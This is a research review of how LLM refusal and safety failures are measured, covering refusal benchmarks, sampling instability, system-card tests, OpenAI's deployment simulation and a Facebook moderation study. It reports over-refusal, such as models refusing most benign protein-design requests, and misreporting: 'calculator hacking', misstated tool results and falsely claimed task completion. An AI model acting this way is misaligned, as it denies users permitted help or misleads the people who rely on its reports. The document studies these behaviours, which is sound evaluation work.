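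The table compares refusal rates on the English part of MORBench with rates on the wider pool that RASS selected it from. Pan and colleagues label the pool "OR-Bench" because they followed that benchmark's method, but they generated the prompts themselves.

| Model | Wider pool | MORBench |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 6.0% | 61.3% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 5.7% | 32.8% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 5.6% | 35.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 1.6% | 2.1% |
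| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 5.2% | 8.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Baichuan2-13B | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 1.5% | 4.3% |

Every model refused more often on MORBench than on the wider pool, but the size of the increase varied widely. LLaMA2-7B refused seven times as often as DeepSeek-R1-14B on MORBench but only 1.2 times as often on the pool. MORBench scores alone would therefore greatly exaggerate the difference between the two models on the pool. The pool is also far from ordinary use, since every prompt in it was meant to look suspicious.

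Some of the increase may come from how Pan and colleagues chose the anchors. They used refusals by the LLaMA2 and DeepSeek-R1 models they later tested, so the anchors probably suit those models' weaknesses. They did not use Baichuan2 or ChatGLM3 to choose the anchors, and those models' refusal rates still rose several-fold, though only to 1.6% and 4.3%. The method sometimes had little effect in other languages. LLaMA2-13B's refusal rate rose from 5% to 6% in Chinese and stayed at 3% in Italian.

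Pan and colleagues also trained models to answer the prompts that RASS selected. LLaMA2's refusal rate on a separate set of 1,000 hard OR-Bench prompts fell from 76.5% to 73.8%. Training on random prompts from the pool lowered it to 75.1%, so the advantage of RASS was about one percentage point. They measured the effect only on borderline prompts, so the experiment doesn't show whether this training changes how models respond to plain requests.

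### How often the same prompt gets a different decision

If a model is near the boundary between refusing a prompt and answering it, small chance variations should be able to change its decision. The most common source of this variation is random sampling. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks words other than the most likely one, and a random seed determines which words it picks.

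Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model graded each reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The table shows the share of prompts for which the grade changed at least once. The last column includes only prompts where fewer than 16 of the 20 replies got the same grade.

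| Model | Five seeds, temperature 0 | Five seeds, temperature 1 | All 20 replies | Fewer than 16 of 20 agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% | 12.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% | 11.8% |

A changed grade doesn't always mean that a prompt is borderline. If a model refuses a prompt with probability $p$, the chance that 20 independent replies include both a refusal and an answer is

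$$1 - p^{20} - (1-p)^{20}.$$

This is 18% even for a prompt that the model refuses 99% of the time, and 99% for one that it refuses 80% of the time. The third column of figures therefore includes many prompts that the model refuses very reliably, and the last column is closer to a count of borderline prompts.

Some changes also come from the grader. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to each of 154 prompts, but the grader still gave mixed grades for 9 of those prompts. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the share of prompts that changed grade, averaged over the four models, fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

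Within each model, prompts that drew more compliance were less stable, with correlations between −0.47 and −0.70. This is consistent with unstable prompts being borderline, but the correlation results partly from how compliance and stability are defined. Most of these prompts drew only refusals, so by definition they have zero compliance and perfect stability.

Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found that 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 about self-harm. A plausible explanation is that safety training doesn't teach the models to classify reproducing copyrighted text consistently as harmful or harmless.

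Larsen concludes that testers should collect at least three replies to each prompt. For Llama at temperature 1, a single reply matched the most common of five grades only 90.3% of the time. Extra replies matter more for predicting whether a model will refuse a particular prompt than for estimating an average failure rate, because accidental refusals and accidental answers tend to balance over hundreds of prompts. One reply to each prompt gives an unbiased estimate of the average if the tester uses the same temperature as the deployed system.

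### Decisions that depend on other users' requests

Even with random sampling turned off, a model's reply can depend on how many other requests the server is processing. Servers combine requests into batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This causes tiny rounding differences, which occasionally change a word and therefore the rest of the reply.

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, measured how often batch conditions change a refusal. In a first experiment on three small models, an automated grader reported changes on 0.51% of safety prompts and 0.14% of questions testing knowledge and reasoning. Only 17 of the 63 changed results Kadadekar read were real changes in behavior, which lowered the estimated rate to about 0.16% and weakened the initial evidence that refusals are especially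 fragile.

The difference also disappeared in a larger test of 15 models, where changes were about equally common on safety prompts and other questions. Rates for individual models ranged from zero to 2.39%. The more a model's wording changed with batch size, the more its refusals tended to change, with a correlation of 0.91.

Kadadekar then reran 55 prompts whose grades had changed before, using the same hardware. The grades of 22 prompts changed again with the standard software, but none changed with software that does the arithmetic the same way for every batch size. This is good evidence that rounding errors caused the changes, at least on that system. Kadadekar assumes that the affected prompts were near the refusal boundary but didn't measure how close they were.

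### How many benchmark prompts are really borderline?

Larsen and Kadadekar mostly tested small models. Jordan (2026) screened larger commercial ones as a preliminary step in a study of persuasion, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*. Jordan combined ten public refusal benchmarks into 7,664 prompts and sent each prompt once to each of six models. When a model refused a prompt that the benchmarks didn't class as harmful, Jordan sent it the same prompt four more times.

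Very few prompts got both refusals and answers in those four attempts. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the most of the six models, with 144, which is under 2% of the pool. Claude Opus 5 had 30 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 9. This fits Gondil's finding that almost no requests get refused about half the time. It also suggests that many prompts in benchmarks of borderline cases aren't borderline for any particular current model.

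The true numbers must be higher, because Jordan didn't repeat the harmful prompts or those that a model answered the first time. If a model refuses a prompt 10% of the time, it has a 90% chance of answering on the first attempt, in which case the prompt is not repeated. The counts also depend on the rule for replies that the two graders disagreed about. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the 9 mixed prompts were 1.9% of the repeated prompts with enough agreed grades, but other reasonable rules gave figures from 1.1% to 29.1%.

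Jordan's screening raises another difficulty in measuring distance from the refusal boundary, which is that a system can have more than one. Some companies run a classifier, a separate program that can stop a request before the model finishes a reply. For Claude Opus 5, the classifier blocked 794 of the 7,664 prompts, and the model itself wrote 790 refusals. The benchmarks had labelled 517 of the blocked prompts as harmless.

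Users would experience both classifier blocks and the model's written refusals as refusals, but they come from two systems with different boundaries. On a set of hard OR-Bench prompts, the classifier blocked 17.4% and Opus 5 refused another 6.2%. A method such as RASS, which examines only the model's representations, would miss the classifier's blocks, which made up nearly three-quarters of these refusals. Training the model to refuse less wouldn't remove those blocks. Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini had no such blocks, so comparing their refusals with Opus 5's written refusals alone would make Opus 5 look more permissive than it is in use.

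### Standard and harder tests in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic directly compared easier and harder prompts in early 2026. Its standard tests had become too easy for recent models, so it built the harder versions described in the February system card for Claude Opus 4.6. The standard set had about 6,000 handwritten prompts, which Anthropic ran in seven languages. The harder set had 140,000 generated prompts, all in English.

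Anthropic made harmful requests harder by hiding some of the signs of bad intent, and harmless ones harder by adding elaborate justifications, such as a claim to be a graduate student writing a thesis.

In English, Opus 4.6 gave a harmless response to 99.11% of the standard harmful requests and 99.18% of the harder ones. Its average on the standard requests across seven languages was 99.64%, and comparing that figure with the 99.18% would wrongly suggest that it did worse on harder requests. The table therefore uses only English results. It includes figures from the April card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic repeated both tests with some changes.

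| Model and card | Failures on harmful requests, standard | Failures on harmful requests, harder | Refusals of harmless requests, standard | Refusals of harmless requests, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | 0.89% | 0.82% | 0.37% | 0.04% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (February) | 0.52% | 0.72% | 0.22% | 0.83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (February) | 1.40% | 1.60% | 0.04% | 8.50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (February) | 1.00% | 1.38% | 0.04% | 6.01% |
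| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 2.36% | 0.86% | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (April) | 2.00% | 0.73% | 0.25% | 0.16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (April) | 1.63% | 0.81% | 0.39% | 0.04% |

In February, failure rates on harmful requests with hidden and open intent never differed by more than 0.4 percentage points. Either these models recognize disguised requests well, or the disguises were weak.

The results on harmless requests were much less regular. Sonnet 4.5 refused almost none of the standard prompts but 8.5% of the harder ones. Opus 4.6 refused more of the standard prompts than Sonnet 4.5 but fewer of the harder ones, so the ranking of the two models reverses between the sets.

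Anthropic attributes Sonnet 4.5's refusals to its tendency to treat long justifications as suspicious. In one example, a medical student preparing a presentation asks for common symptoms of chemical exposure and gives several paragraphs of background. Sonnet 4.5 treated the background as a sign of deception and refused, while Opus 4.6 answered. The background moved the request toward Sonnet 4.5's refusal boundary but apparently not toward Opus 4.6's. A prompt's difficulty can therefore depend partly on the model.

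Opus 4.6 did better on the harder set than on the standard set because only the standard set included high-yield explosives, a category on which the model was unusually cautious.

### Did Claude Mythos Preview do better on harder requests?

The April card reports that, across all languages, Claude Mythos Preview gave a harmless response to 97.84% of standard harmful requests and 99.14% of harder ones. It therefore failed 2.5 times as often on the easier requests (2.16% compared with 0.86%). This confirms a result that seems to contradict the usual assumption that a model that passes hard cases will do at least as well on easy ones.

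Language can't explain the difference, because the standard result was slightly worse in English alone. Anthropic attributes the difference to a category on illegal and controlled substances that it had added to the standard test but not to the harder one. Mythos Preview failed on more than 25% of the requests in that category.

Anthropic doesn't give the category's share of the test, but a modest share would be enough to explain why the overall failure rate is higher than the 0.86% on the harder set. If the share were 6%, roughly that of one topic among 16 equal ones, a 25% failure rate in the category would add 1.5 percentage points to the total. The other 94% of requests would contribute the remaining 0.66 points or so, which means a failure rate of about 0.7% among them, slightly below the rate on the harder set.

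Opus 4.6 appears in both cards. Its English failure rate on standard harmful requests rose from 0.89% in February to 1.63% in April, while its rate on the harder set stayed almost the same. The model was the same, so changes to the standard test probably caused most of the increase. Anthropic also made other routine updates, so the new category may not account for the whole increase.

The Mythos Preview result is therefore limited evidence against the assumption. The model scored 99.14% on a difficult test but failed on over a quarter of the plainer requests in a category that the test left out, much as the earlier invented test set missed failures on harmless requests. The result doesn't show that the model handled disguised requests better than plain requests of the same kind.

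A fairer test would compare plain and disguised versions of the same requests within each category. Anthropic generated such pairs while building the harder set but didn't give separate results for them in its February card. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports somewhat more failures on harmful requests than for recent Claude models, and it lists no separate harder test.

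## Hard-prompt scores compared with failure rates in production

Even a fair comparison of plain and disguised requests wouldn't show how often a model fails in use. OpenAI can measure this from its conversation records. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which OpenAI published in June 2026, compares models' scores on Challenging Prompts with their failure rates in ChatGPT. The study covers the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer, and about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

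### Two ways to forecast failures

Challenging Prompts is a set of cases that earlier models handled badly. Graders count how many of a new model's answers to these prompts break OpenAI's policies, and OpenAI uses the results in its system cards and in decisions about launching models. These error rates don't represent average traffic, so the researchers had to convert them before using them as forecasts.

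Deployment simulation starts from a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. The researchers cut off each conversation after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. If 40 of 100,000 replies contain harassment, they forecast the same rate in production. The simulation stops after one reply because, in early experiments, continuing for several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

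GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for 20 kinds of behavior. Eleven involve disallowed content, and most of the others involve dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search. Challenging Prompts cover only nine of the eleven kinds of disallowed content. After each release, GPT-5 Thinking graded real conversations with the new model in the same way. A consistent grading mistake would affect both the forecast and the outcome, so a forecast could look accurate even if both were wrong.

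The study's production data covers only part of OpenAI's traffic. It leaves out business customers, developers using OpenAI's API, coding sessions, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

### How far test scores are from production rates

The table shows results for GPT-5.4 in the nine categories that both methods cover. Every column of figures except the first gives failures per 100,000 replies.

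| Category | Failures on Challenging Prompts | Production rate | Estimate from Challenging Prompts | Estimate from simulation | GPT-5.2's production rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 47.6 | 36.5 | 56.0 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 12.1 | 11.5 | 11.4 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 53.9 | 92.1 | 88.7 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 18.6 | 25.1 | 17.8 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 | 6.6 | 7.9 | 7.2 |
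| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | 23.7 | 15.9 | 24.9 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 13.2 |

GPT-5.4 failed on 21.0% of the harassment prompts but in only 0.0634% of production replies, a rate about 330 times lower. The test rate is about 60 times the production rate for sexual content and more than 1,200 times for violence, so no single factor would convert test scores into production rates. Violence has the second-highest failure rate on the test but only the fifth-highest in production, because the test doesn't reflect how often users make each kind of request.

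GPT-5.4 scored 0.0% on the tests for extremism and non-violent wrongdoing, meaning that it failed on none of the prompts, yet in production it failed 4.6 and 11.4 times per 100,000 replies, respectively. These results can both be right because the tests are too small to detect such low failure rates. The test for non-violent wrongdoing has roughly 300 prompts, judging by the estimates that OpenAI derived from it. By the rule of three, no failures on 300 prompts is consistent with a failure rate of up to 1% on similar prompts, and the production rate was about 0.01%. The model may also have learned to handle the kinds of request that earlier models failed on, so that its remaining failures come from other kinds.

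### Converting a test score into a production rate

To give the hard prompts a fair chance, the researchers estimated how test scores had related to production rates in the past. If $x$ is a model's failure rate on the test and $q$ its failure rate in production, they assumed for each category that

$$\log q = \alpha \log x + \beta .$$

They fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the three earlier models, then used GPT-5.4's test failure rate to predict its failure rate in production. On harassment, GPT-5 had failed on 24.1% of test prompts and 32.0 times per 100,000 in production, GPT-5.1 on 29.4% and 70.4 times, and GPT-5.2 on 19.0% and 56.0 times. The fitted $\alpha$ is about 0.43, so doubling the test failure rate goes with about 35% more failures in production. GPT-5.4 failed on 21.0% of test prompts, for which the fitted line predicts 47.6 failures per 100,000. The true rate was 63.4, and the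 simulation's estimate of 36.5 was further off.

However, three points are very few for fitting a line. On sexual content, the model with the fewest test failures had the highest production rate and the model with the most had the lowest, so the fitted line slopes downward, with an $\alpha$ of about −0.96. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse on the test than any of the others, so the line predicted that its production rate would fall to 53.9, but it rose to 110.2.

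A score of zero causes another difficulty because zero has no logarithm. The researchers replaced each rate of $K$ failures in $N$ trials with $(K + \tfrac{1}{2})/(N + 1)$, a standard correction called Jeffreys smoothing. The estimate for a model with no failures then depends on how many prompts the test contains. The resulting estimate was 16 times too low for non-violent wrongdoing and dozens of times too low for extremism, where all four models scored zero.

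In the other seven categories, the estimates were within a factor of about 2.1 of the actual rates. However, the line already includes the production rates of earlier models, which are a good guide without any test. Repeating GPT-5.2's rate would have been more accurate than the converted score in five of the nine categories, and its largest error would have been less than sixfold. In this comparison, the hard prompts added almost nothing to what OpenAI already knew about its previous model.

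A model's scores also change from one system card to the next. The study uses figures from the GPT-5.4 card, where GPT-5.1 failed on 16.3% of prompts about non-violent wrongdoing. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI puts GPT-5.1's failure rate in that category at 1.0%, and explains that it retests the latest versions of older models and that the evaluations vary. A line fitted to scores from one card would give bad estimates when applied to scores from the other. In the GPT-5.5 card, GPT-5.5 also failed on 7.5% of the extremism prompts, after three models in a row had failed on none.

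### What the preregistered test showed

OpenAI registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4, and the statistical tests it would apply to them, on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, one day before anyone on the team looked at the production results.

The tests use a score that penalizes a forecast for making the actual outcome seem unlikely. If the forecast is $p$ and graders flag $K$ of $N$ production replies, the score is

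$$-\frac{1}{N}\Big[K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\Big],$$

and lower is better. The simulation scored better than the converted hard-prompt estimates in six of nine categories. To judge whether this could be luck, the researchers took the difference between the two methods' scores in each category. If neither method were better, each difference would be as likely to favor one as the other. Nine differences have 512 possible combinations of signs, and 24 of those combinations produce an average at least as favorable to the simulation as the real one. The p-value is therefore 24/512, or 0.047.

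The team reached that final figure after correcting two mistakes that it found after seeing the results. An error in converting the test scores had made the hard prompts look worse than they were. The team had also miscopied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the previous model's rates look like a worse guide. The table shows the p-values at each stage.

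| Stage | Simulation better than hard prompts | Simulation better than the previous model's rates |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of March 6, before release | 0.135 | 0.642 |
| Forecasts of April 20, before the team saw the results | 0.006 | 0.199 |
| After corrections | 0.047 | 0.657 |

The researchers write that the 0.047 result shouldn't count as confirmatory, since they made the last changes after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts they made before release weren't statistically significant. About 97% of the simulation's net advantage over hard prompts comes from extremism and non-violent wrongdoing, where the test scores were zero, and sexual content, where the line sloped the wrong way. The result is good evidence that converting scores in this way can fail badly, and weaker evidence that the simulation is better where the conversion works.

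In at least one category, harassment, the revised simulation was less accurate than OpenAI's earlier estimate. In its system card for GPT-5.4, OpenAI had estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with its harassment policy, which implies about 47 violations per 100,000. The revised forecast was 36.5, and the actual rate was 63.4.

The simulation scored better than the assumption that nothing would change in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It scored better in 8 of the 11 categories where the production rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. A company can't use this pattern to choose a method, because it learns which rates have changed only after release. Still, the simulation can predict a change, which repeating the old rate never can. For example, GPT-5.2 misreported what its tools had done in 65 of 100,000 replies. The simulation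 forecast 198 for GPT-5.4, and the actual figure was 207.

### Predicting whether a new model will be worse

To decide whether to release a model, it may be enough to know which failures will become more common. The three upgrades and nine categories give 27 comparisons, and the production rate changed at least 1.5-fold in 13 of them. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those 13, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

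Three of the hard prompts' six misses were ties, because every model scored zero on extremism and the scores therefore predicted no direction. In the ten cases where the hard prompts did predict a direction, they were right seven times and the simulation was right nine times. Both methods did poorly on the 14 smaller changes, where the hard prompts were right nine times and the simulation eight. Excluding the ties, the hard prompts were right in 16 of 24 cases across changes of all sizes, and the simulation in 17.

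The simulation's overall lead in predicting the direction of change depends almost entirely on extremism, and its success there is less impressive than it looks. It forecast 1.3 failures per 100,000 for each of the three new models, while the actual rates were 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6. It got the directions right because its simulated rate for the preceding model was below 1.3 the first time, above it the second and below it the third. The actual rates are also based on very few failures, since 0.8 per 100,000 in roughly 200,000 conversations is about two flagged replies.

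Test scores can correctly predict the direction of each change from one model to the next but still rank models several releases apart in the wrong order. For hate, the hard-prompt scores predicted the direction of all three changes correctly. But GPT-5.4 failed on about half as many of these prompts as GPT-5 (5.7% compared with 11.7%), while producing hateful content more than three times as often in production (39.0 compared with 11.4 per 100,000). Some of that increase may come from changes in what people asked for over those seven months.

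### Where the simulation goes wrong

Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, simulated and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically produce a forecast of about 7 or 15. Some errors were much larger. For GPT-5.4, the forecast rate of calculator hacking (passing off arithmetic as a web search) was 1.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast implied a large fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate roughly tripled.

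To find the cause of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own production conversations. Because the users' messages were the same as in production, any difference in failure rates had to come from how the simulation ran the model. To isolate the effect of a change in what users ask, the researchers also compared GPT-5.4's simulated replies in these conversations with its simulated replies in GPT-5.2's conversations. How the simulation ran the model accounted for most of the largest errors. If the simulation had reproduced production conditions perfectly, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold.

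OpenAI suspects that the error came mainly from the software it used to generate the replies, which differed from the software that serves users, and says it has since fixed this. That is encouraging, because engineering faults are easier to correct than errors caused by unpredictable users. But OpenAI arrived at this explanation after seeing the error, and only further forecasts can show whether the fix worked. The GPT-5.5 card, published two days after the team first saw the production results, still warned of "sometimes significant biases" in the estimates. It also noted that removing personal details from conversations may cause graders to flag facts as made up when they are not.

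Even a perfect simulation could mispredict failure rates, because they change over time. For the typical category, the failure rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models. Updates to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain some of the weekly variation. The researchers conclude that they should probably have used only the most recent conversations, instead of sampling from the previous model's whole period of use.

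Tools make realistic simulation harder. A coding agent may read files, run programs and contact other services hundreds of times in one task. OpenAI can't let an untested model do this on live systems, so it had another model simulate the tools' responses. It then showed GPT-5.4 pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked which was real. At first, GPT-5.4 picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, after OpenAI gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. With these additions, GPT-5.4 misbehaved at similar rates in simulation and in employees' real coding sessions. This tested the simulator on a model already in use, which is easier than forecasting a new model's behavior.

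Simulation can also reveal failures that nobody has thought to test for. OpenAI says an automated search of GPT-5.1's simulated replies would have found calculator hacking before release, although it ran the search afterward. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI registered a prediction that no new kind of misaligned behavior would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, and a search of roughly 700,000 production conversations found none. This conclusion assumes that the search detects any behavior that appears at least ten times. OpenAI's evidence for that assumption is that the search detected calculator hacking, which was unusually common.

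OpenAI now publishes both kinds of evidence. Its system card for GPT-5.6 has a section on Challenging Prompts, followed by one that uses deployment simulation to forecast changes in disallowed content. In *GPT-5.6*, a commentary on the card, thezvi welcomes the attention to actual traffic and treats failures on the hard prompts mainly as a warning sign, because a developer that can't stop its model from producing gore may have other problems controlling it.

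### Using public conversations instead

Outside testers can replay conversations from WildChat, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. In 2023 and 2024, its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to share what they wrote. OpenAI replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with its newer models and compared the results with those from production.

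Estimates based on WildChat were off by an average of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for those based on recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat estimates also identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, which is modestly better than chance. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the comparison to five models, including the older o3, and found that 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. That is a wide margin for any single estimate, though the production rates ranged over four orders of magnitude.

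The old WildChat conversations could still bring out new failures. GPT-5.1 used its search tool as a calculator about as often in them as in production, although the models that originally took part did not do this. WildChat was much less useful for six kinds of misbehavior that Sheahan and Carroll associate with longer tasks and tools, such as falsely claiming to have finished a job. The raw errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so they offered few chances for such failures.

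Outside testers usually can't see a model's private reasoning. Hiding that reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behavior only slightly, from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. But the error roughly tripled for replies that conceal the model's uncertainty, presumably because the uncertainty often appears only in the reasoning.

### Do stress tests rank models correctly?

A test that can't predict failure rates can still show which of two models is safer. The best result of this kind comes from comparing WildChat with Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages long artificial conversations to provoke serious misconduct such as deceiving users or undermining human oversight. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned replies. Eleven of these models also had published Petri scores. The two methods ranked the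 11 almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.973, and agreed on which model was better in 53 of 55 pairs.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement and don't choose between them. A model may have a general tendency toward safe behavior that shows in ordinary conversations and also governs what it does under pressure. If so, results from stress tests and everyday use would predict each other well. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults that turn up in any conversation, such as making things up or following instructions too eagerly. In that case, we could learn little from the agreement about the rare and serious misconduct that Petri's scenarios are meant to provoke.

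Ranking the models separately on Petri's most serious failures could distinguish these two possibilities. A third possibility is that newer models do better on both measures, which could by itself produce much of the agreement. Sheahan and Carroll also had to infer some of the models' names from release dates, because the published Petri chart didn't label every point. They acknowledge that the OpenAI model they used as a judge might favor other OpenAI models. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. WildChat is much closer to ordinary use than Petri is, but it isn't production traffic.

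Other comparisons show that agreement depends heavily on what goes into a score. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, checked whether a public safety leaderboard ranks models in the same order as newly written harmful prompts. They had a language model write the prompts from records of real AI incidents and favored prompts on which models disagreed. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. (For WildChat and Petri it would be about 0.93.)

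Models' rankings on the leaderboard's overall safety score were almost unrelated to their rankings on the new prompts ($\tau$ = −0.016). Llama 3.3 70B scored 93.8% on the leaderboard and 51.7% on the new prompts, while Qwen3.5-27B went from 85.6% to 99.1%. The rankings differed because the leaderboard averages seven tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests with two tests of whether its output contains harmful language, and models that did well on the new prompts tended to do worse on those two. When Deniz and colleagues kept only the seven refusal tests, $\tau$ rose to 0.67, so about five in six pairs of models were in the same order. Refusal scores can therefore carry over fairly well to unfamiliar harmful prompts. But this is agreement between two hard tests, because the new prompts were also deliberately difficult.

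A much larger audit, *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), covers 7.1 million responses from 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The prompts came from four public test sets, including OR-Bench, which contains harmless prompts that look suspicious, and BOLD, which consists of mostly innocuous text openings from Wikipedia. The published refusal rates on these two sets have a rank correlation of about 0.87, so models that refuse many borderline prompts also tend to refuse more plain ones.

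This is some of the best evidence that rankings from borderline cases can carry over, at least for over-refusal. It doesn't show that the refusal rates themselves carry over, and there are exceptions to the rankings. Airavata, a small Indian model, refused 40.7% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts, far more than any other model, but only 0.62% of the BOLD prompts. Llama-2-7B refused 10.4% of the OR-Bench prompts and 8.9% of the BOLD prompts.

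Across the 21 models, however, how often a model refused harmless prompts did not predict how often it complied with harmful ones (the correlation was −0.032). A value near zero suggests that models differ both in how cautious they are and in how well they tell harmless prompts from harmful ones. Differences in caution alone would make the correlation strongly negative, because models that refused more harmless prompts would comply with fewer harmful ones. Differences in the ability to tell them apart would, alone, make it positive. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts but complied with 29.7% of the harmful ones, while both figures were below 1% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

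The choice of grader affects measured rates of harmful compliance more than measured rates of over-refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas had two models grade the responses, and the correlation between the graders' rates was 0.990 for over-refusal and 0.356 for harmful compliance. Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful compliance was 0.11% with one grader and 1.12% with the other, mainly because they gave different grades to replies that include a warning and then help anyway. This tenfold difference is larger than most of the differences between models that OpenAI was trying to forecast.

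Rankings by refusal rate can also reward a model for refusing everything. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) uses 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Each set applies the same task to an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and either a toxin or a pathogen under the strictest controls. Kimi K2.6 refused 94.6% of all requests, the most of 19 models, so it would rank first if refusal were treated as safety. But it also refused 91.5% of the requests about human proteins.

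To measure how well each model distinguished between the groups instead, Weidener and colleagues subtracted its refusal rate on the human-protein requests from its rate on the most dangerous group (Youden's $J$). Grok 4.20, only seventh by refusal rate, came first with 0.79, while Kimi scored 0.04. The ranking depends on which requests a model ought to refuse, and that is contestable because even the most dangerous group consists of requests with a plausible research purpose. When the researchers replaced that group with 15 requests that openly sought to cause harm, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 0.13 to 0.92 and GPT-5.4 Mini's fell from 0.38 to 0.06.

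Claude Opus 4.5 and a later version, Opus 4.7, both refused every request in the study's most dangerous group, so a test made up only of those requests would show no difference between them. But on the requests about human proteins, the refusal rate rose from 32.9% with Opus 4.5 to 76.6% with Opus 4.7.

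## What refusals and removals do to users, estimated at the margin

When Claude refuses to help with an ordinary human protein, the biologist who asked may switch to another model, do the work by hand or drop it. Refusal rates don't show which of these happens. An experiment that answered or refused requests at random could, but it would mean answering some dangerous ones, so researchers have instead looked for cases in deployed systems where the decision could easily have gone the other way.

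### Deleting comments on Facebook

Facebook uses a classifier to score comments for violence and incitement. It hides comments that score above one threshold, so readers see them only if they choose to show all comments. It deletes comments that score above a higher threshold and warns the people who wrote them. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) applied regression discontinuity at both thresholds in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*.

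The data cover 412 million public comments that American adults posted in English between June and August 2022. For each thread, and separately for each user, the researchers found the first comment that scored within 0.05 of a threshold. They then counted the comments that followed and, as a measure of rule-breaking, how many of those Facebook hid or deleted. The design is fuzzy because Facebook may delete a lower-scoring comment after users report it, and other systems exempt some higher-scoring ones.

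The table shows the estimated effects of a deletion, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

| Whose later comments | Change in comments | Change in comments hidden or deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in threads of up to 20 comments | −13.2 (−21.2 to −5.1) | −0.95 (−1.59 to −0.30) |
| The same threads, without the original commenter | −7.4 (−13.4 to −1.4) | −0.88 (−1.53 to −0.22) |
| First-time offenders, over 7 days | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.08) |
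| First-time offenders, over 28 days | −2.0 (−10.1 to 6.1) | −0.19 (−0.29 to −0.09) |
| Repeat offenders, over 28 days | −9.8 (−42.0 to 22.3) | −0.28 (−0.48 to −0.07) |

Deletion reduced first-time offenders' commenting over the following week by about a third and their rule-breaking by about half. For comparison, first-time offenders just below the deletion threshold wrote about 13 comments that week, and Facebook hid or deleted 0.23 of them on average. Because rule-breaking fell by a larger proportion than commenting, some people probably became more careful as well as writing less. Other people in short threads also broke the rules less. In threads that already had more than 20 comments, the estimates were too imprecise to show an effect.

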